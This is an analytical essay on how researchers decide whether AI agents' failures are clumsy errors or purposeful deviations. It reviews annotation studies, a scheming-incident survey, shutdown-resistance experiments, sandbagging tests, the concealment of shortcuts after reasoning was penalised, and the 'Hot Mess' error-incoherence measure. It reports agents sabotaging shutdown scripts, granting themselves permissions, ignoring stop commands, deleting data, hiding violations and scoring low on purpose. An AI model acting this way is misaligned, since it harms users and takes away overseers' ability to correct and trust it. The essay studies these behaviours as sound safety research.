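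Annotators could agree this often about intent even if it is hard to judge, because they considered it only for runs that had passed the other three checks, and nearly all of those runs probably got the same answer. Three raters who each answered "deliberate" at random 99.7% of the time would also be unanimous in about 99% of cases (0.997³). Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but Jones and colleagues do not report it for each question.

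The annotators also counted any reasoning that suggested goal-directed action towards the harm as deliberate planning, so many mistakes of judgement would qualify. In the paper's main example, a user asks for a login account with limited access, and the agent loosens a login setting for the whole system because it misreads the request as requiring that. The agent meant to change the setting but didn't realise it was departing from what the user wanted. Jones and colleagues' question can therefore separate slips from planned actions, but not mistakes of judgement from purposeful deviations.

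*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher kappa, 0.84, for categories that depend less on judging intent. Three annotators labelled 2,264 actions as on-task or as one of three kinds of off-task action: following malicious instructions planted in the environment, causing harm without such an attack, or doing something irrelevant. The annotators could mostly decide by comparing the action with the user's request. The scheme attributes all harm without an attack to the agent's limitations, such as faulty reasoning, so a harmful shortcut taken on purpose gets the same label as one taken in confusion.

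The way Ning and colleagues built their data may also have made it easier for raters to agree. Harmful actions are rare in ordinary runs, so the researchers gave agents harmful subgoals as separate tasks and spliced the resulting actions into those runs. The spliced actions probably stand out, and although they are labelled "unintended", the agents performed them on instruction. Before the labelling began, an annotator also removed uninformative steps, including clicks on empty parts of the screen, so some of the clumsiest errors never reached the raters.

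### Counting doubtful cases as accidents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for purposeful behaviour outside the laboratory. They defined scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but also counted related behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned. They searched X, where people post screenshots of AI agents behaving strangely. A quick automatic screen narrowed about 3.4 million posts from between October 2025 and March 2026 to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. After merging duplicates, they had 698 incidents that scored at least 5, the level at which scheming-related behaviour becomes a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. 516 of these incidents scored exactly 5.

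The scoring prompt instructed Opus 4.6 to "default to mundane error" when in doubt. This protects agents from false accusations but also lowers the count of deliberate incidents. Suppose people post 100 incidents, of which 20 are plainly deliberate, 30 are plainly accidental and 50 are unclear. If 20 of the unclear ones were also deliberate, the correct count would be 40, but the rule would give 20.

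The same rule can create a false trend. Suppose the next year brings 100 incidents exactly like the first 100, except that users post longer transcripts, which make it possible to classify half of the unclear cases. The count would rise from 20 to 30 even though agents behaved the same way.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the quick screen rose by a factor of only 1.7. They list more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes. Better evidence in the posts could be another. The count of 698 is not a safe minimum, because fake screenshots and exaggerated stories inflate it, even though the default rule lowers it.

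To check the scores, two people rated 52 posts and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70. Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. These figures are not comparable with the 0.453 above, because this version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses and the sample deliberately mixed relevant and irrelevant posts. Also, the raters were scoring the strength of the evidence, which depends on much more than intent.

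The most damaging incidents were often the hardest to interpret as purposeful. One user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted the contents of an entire drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misinterpreted instructions may explain such cases better than a hidden goal does.

They also note that the mundane explanation becomes less plausible for some behaviour as models improve. This is reasonable when judging a single incident, since an agent that reliably follows complicated instructions is less likely to have misread a simple one. But the reasoning becomes circular when someone counts these judgments to decide whether clumsy errors have declined. A judge that assumes newer models rarely blunder will classify more of their odd actions as purposeful, and the count will then seem to confirm that their remaining failures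 are deliberate.

### Whether the agent knew the rule

An agent can depart from a rule on purpose only if it is aware of the rule. A rule can be in the agent's prompt and still be overlooked, as it was by some agents in the inbox experiment on compaction.

Evidence of a purposeful deviation is stronger when the agent restates the rule just before breaking it. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list, OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in a read-only mode, then gave itself wider permissions and wrote a file. Codex is unlikely to have forgotten the restriction, but it may have treated the user's request as overriding it.

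An agent's later confession is much weaker evidence, as the Replit case showed. Another agent in the collection deleted or archived hundreds of emails despite repeated commands to stop, and later acknowledged that it had violated its instructions. If the harness had held those commands back until a batch of deletions finished, the agent would not have ignored them, but it could still have written the same apology.

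Users also leave many rules unstated. Jones and colleagues found that vague requests to clean up files led agents to delete too much. A competent assistant should perhaps infer which files to keep, but an agent that fails to do so hasn't knowingly broken a rule.

### Clearer instructions and the shutdown dispute

Researchers can test for confusion by clarifying the instructions and running the agent again. If the behaviour disappears, confusion becomes a more likely explanation. The best-known use of this test is in a dispute that began in 2025, when Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 sometimes did so even after being told to allow the shutdown.

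For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers built a similar test, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. After its third request, a message announced that the next request would shut the machine down, which would prevent it from submitting anything. The researchers counted an agent as compliant only if it made that request immediately. They ran each version 1,000 times:

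| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| Also told that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the answers are in | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive does. When Gemini failed to comply, the explanation in its reasoning was that it needed to finish the maths or at least save its progress. In 89% of the failures that followed an advance instruction, its reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

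Because compliance was defined strictly, the 16% of runs that failed after an advance instruction include some in which Gemini tried to disable the shutdown script and others in which it only looked at files. Gemini also sometimes stopped making requests in a mistaken attempt to accept the shutdown, which could count as resistance. In one message, the researchers both set the priority and told Gemini to keep making requests, so the rise from 84% to 100% reflects both changes.

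Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind's researchers tested Palisade's wording in their environment and found it less effective than their own wording. The two results are compatible, since both show that wording has a large effect. Even zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

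In the discussion below the post, a critic argued that an agent that complies after a clearer instruction may still have resisted shutdown on purpose before. It may recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but give more weight to an explicit order. Such an order would then stop the resistance without removing the reasoning behind it. A defender of the post replied that the goal of finishing one assigned task is enough to explain the results, without assuming a general tendency to self-preservation. Neither side now attributes most of the resistance to a wish to survive.

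An agent that disables a shutdown script because it wants to finish its maths has not made a slip, whether or not it also wants to avoid being shut down. If it understood that it was supposed to allow the shutdown, this was a purposeful deviation. If it thought finishing the maths came first, it made a mistake of judgement. Clearer instructions would help in both cases, and might also prevent a lapse by making the rule harder to overlook. The test is therefore good evidence against a goal strong enough to override a clear order, but it can't show which kind of failure occurred.

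### Incentives that turn out to be misread instructions

Another test is to change what the agent stands to gain or lose. An accidental error should not depend on the reward for making it. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, describe a case in which DeepSeek R1 seemed to respond to such an incentive. It took an arithmetic test after reading a document that said a score above 50% would prevent its deployment and lead to further training to remove its abilities. The model could get nearly everything right, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of its runs.

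R1's reasoning suggested a different cause. R1 often quoted a sentence saying that the user wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed, and concluded that the user was asking for a low score. Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and rewrote the document so that the passage on consequences no longer seemed addressed to the model. R1's rate of low scores fell to 4.2%, and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero. The o3 result is less certain because the researchers could not read o3's full reasoning.

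Their changes may have done more than clarify the request. Moving the consequences to a less prominent place, or marking them as a note for developers, could also lead a model to give them less weight. In their companion piece, *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson call changes to the prompt their most effective way of testing a motive, but warn that it can be unclear what a given change alters.

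### What the agent wrote in its reasoning

A model's written reasoning can suggest hypotheses, as R1's did, but the motives it states can differ from those that drive the model's behaviour. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to make an email pitch to investors more compelling. While reading the company's files, the model found that the main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. It disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs, though it hadn't been asked to.

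In its reasoning and explanations, Kimi cited ethics, legal duties and the need to protect investors, often all at once. The researchers removed these considerations from the files one at a time. Removing the ethical content cut disclosure to 35%. That drop was roughly three times as large as the effect of any other single change, although ethics was not the motive Kimi cited most often. Disclosure also depended on who received the email, ranging from 88% for the company's board to 11% for a landlord. Ethical concern alone doesn't explain that difference.

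Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

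Anyone counting shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have looked more like clumsy errors, because the clearest evidence of purpose was gone. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A fall in admitted shortcuts between generations is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless the models' reasoning was trained in similar ways. Some agents show no reasoning at all, including OpenAI's Operator, which Jones and colleagues also tested.

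### What the agent concealed

Concealment seems to be stronger evidence of purpose, since an agent that hides an action presumably registered that someone might object to it. But a false report can also be a mistake. In another incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved some files, and confirmed this when the user asked twice. The contents were only in its context window, and were lost when the harness compacted the history. The researchers list this under strategic deception, but an agent that had confused what was in its context with what was on the disk would have given the same answers.

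An agent may also hide something because its environment suggests it. Gerson and Aditya had a model summarise every file in a folder, including a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, with instructions to leave certain files out of the summary to avoid retraining. A model that omits them could be protecting itself or following the note. In another of their environments, DeepSeek R1 did conceal evidence of past tampering with a test, but apparently to stay consistent with what the environment presented as its own earlier behaviour, a motive few observers would have guessed.

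The tests are more convincing when several give the same result. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected result from a tool. According to the post, the model stated the relevant rule in its reasoning and noted that it could comply by refusing. It then broke the rule, hid this from the user and reasoned about hiding it. This behavior is very hard to explain as a slip or a lapse. Still, the evidence of knowledge and motive comes from the same written reasoning, so these signs are not independent.

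A purposeful deviation doesn't have to be secret, since an agent that thinks a shortcut is acceptable may openly report it in its final summary. Developers are also unsure how to classify some of their own agents' behavior. According to ABC News (October 2026), OpenAI could not determine whether two incidents it had disclosed that month were merely cases of over-persistence.

### Whether the errors go in one direction

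An agent that pursues an unwanted goal should tend to err in ways that serve it, while accidents should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value near 1 means almost all of its error comes from inconsistency.

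Suppose a question has five options, A to E, and A is correct. We can write each answer as five numbers, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). A model picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.

- A wrong answer differs from the correct one by 1 in two places, so its squared error is 2. With 40% wrong answers, the average error is 0.80.
- The model's average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0). Its squared distance from the correct answer is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which is the bias².
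- The variance is the remainder, 0.80 − 0.32 = 0.48, or 0.60 of the error.

If the wrong answers instead fall equally on B, C, D and E, the bias² is 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.20. The variance is then 0.60, or 0.75 of the error. The table adds two more cases:

| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% A, 40% B | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 60% A, 10% each for B, C, D and E | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
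| 90% A, 10% B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

This is the squared-error version. Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version based on probabilities, and found the same general patterns with both.

### What the experiments found

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, as well as questions about AI safety, and wrote patches for bugs in SWE-bench. The researchers recorded which of a project's tests each patch passed and measured how far it was from passing them all.

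Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on all of these tasks. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were more incoherent than the shorter ones but about as accurate.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error), so they may have learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

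Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but didn't change bias. Agents can rarely use this method directly, because they can't average actions they have already taken, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But they used tasks with clear, correct targets, and they would expect bias to dominate as a model improved if its developers had trained it towards the wrong objective.

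### The critics of the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objects that Anthropic's paper defines "incoherence" technically but draws conclusions from the everyday meaning. A model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent even if it were almost always right. RobertM also reads most of the results on model size as showing that incoherence stays flat or falls as models grow. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions. In the experiment with the mathematical surface, the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, so it tells us little about models that pursue the wrong goal.

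In a reply, the paper's team accepted some of this criticism, including that parts of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, but the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

The finding about longer reasoning holds up better, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. If so, longer attempts at the same question would vary more in their answers, whichever model wrote them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic observation but argues that the measure lumps together failures that have different causes and fixes.

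Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error simply because the model is wrong less often. When a model picks one particular wrong option with probability q, the error is 2q and the bias² is 2q², so variance makes up 1 − q of the error. If the model improves from 40% wrong answers to 10%, that share rises from 0.60 to 0.90, even though its wrong answers are all the same. A rising share on such a question therefore doesn't show that the errors have become more scattered.

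### Why neither term measures purpose

The same formula applies to an agent that either follows a rule or breaks it in one particular way. If it breaks the rule in 90% of runs, variance is 10% of the error. If it breaks the rule in 10% of runs, variance is 90%. The reason for breaking it does not enter the calculation:

| | Clumsy error | Purposeful deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly bias | A trained formatting habit spoils 90% of calls | The agent skips a slow test in 90% of runs |
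| Mostly variance | The agent misclicks in 10% of runs | The agent skips the slow test in 10% of runs |

An agent can therefore make the same error consistently out of harmless habit, or make one occasionally by choice. Even a trained habit may count mostly as variance if it appears only now and then, as the invented arguments in Claude's edits did. An agent that chooses its shortcuts to suit the situation will look inconsistent unless researchers know which features of the situation affect its choice.

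Some purposeful deviations don't appear in either term. Hägele and colleagues scored SWE-bench patches by the tests they passed, so an agent that ignored a user's restriction but produced a patch that passed every test would have no error. This scoring would also miss the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found in solved tasks.

Repeating a task shows how often an agent deviates, but changing the task is a better way to find out why. If an agent sometimes skips a slow test, for example, researchers could make the test fast and change nothing else. If the agent then stops skipping it, saving time was probably part of the reason, even if it had skipped the test in only one run in ten. A formatting habit, however consistent, should continue at about the same rate after the test is made faster.
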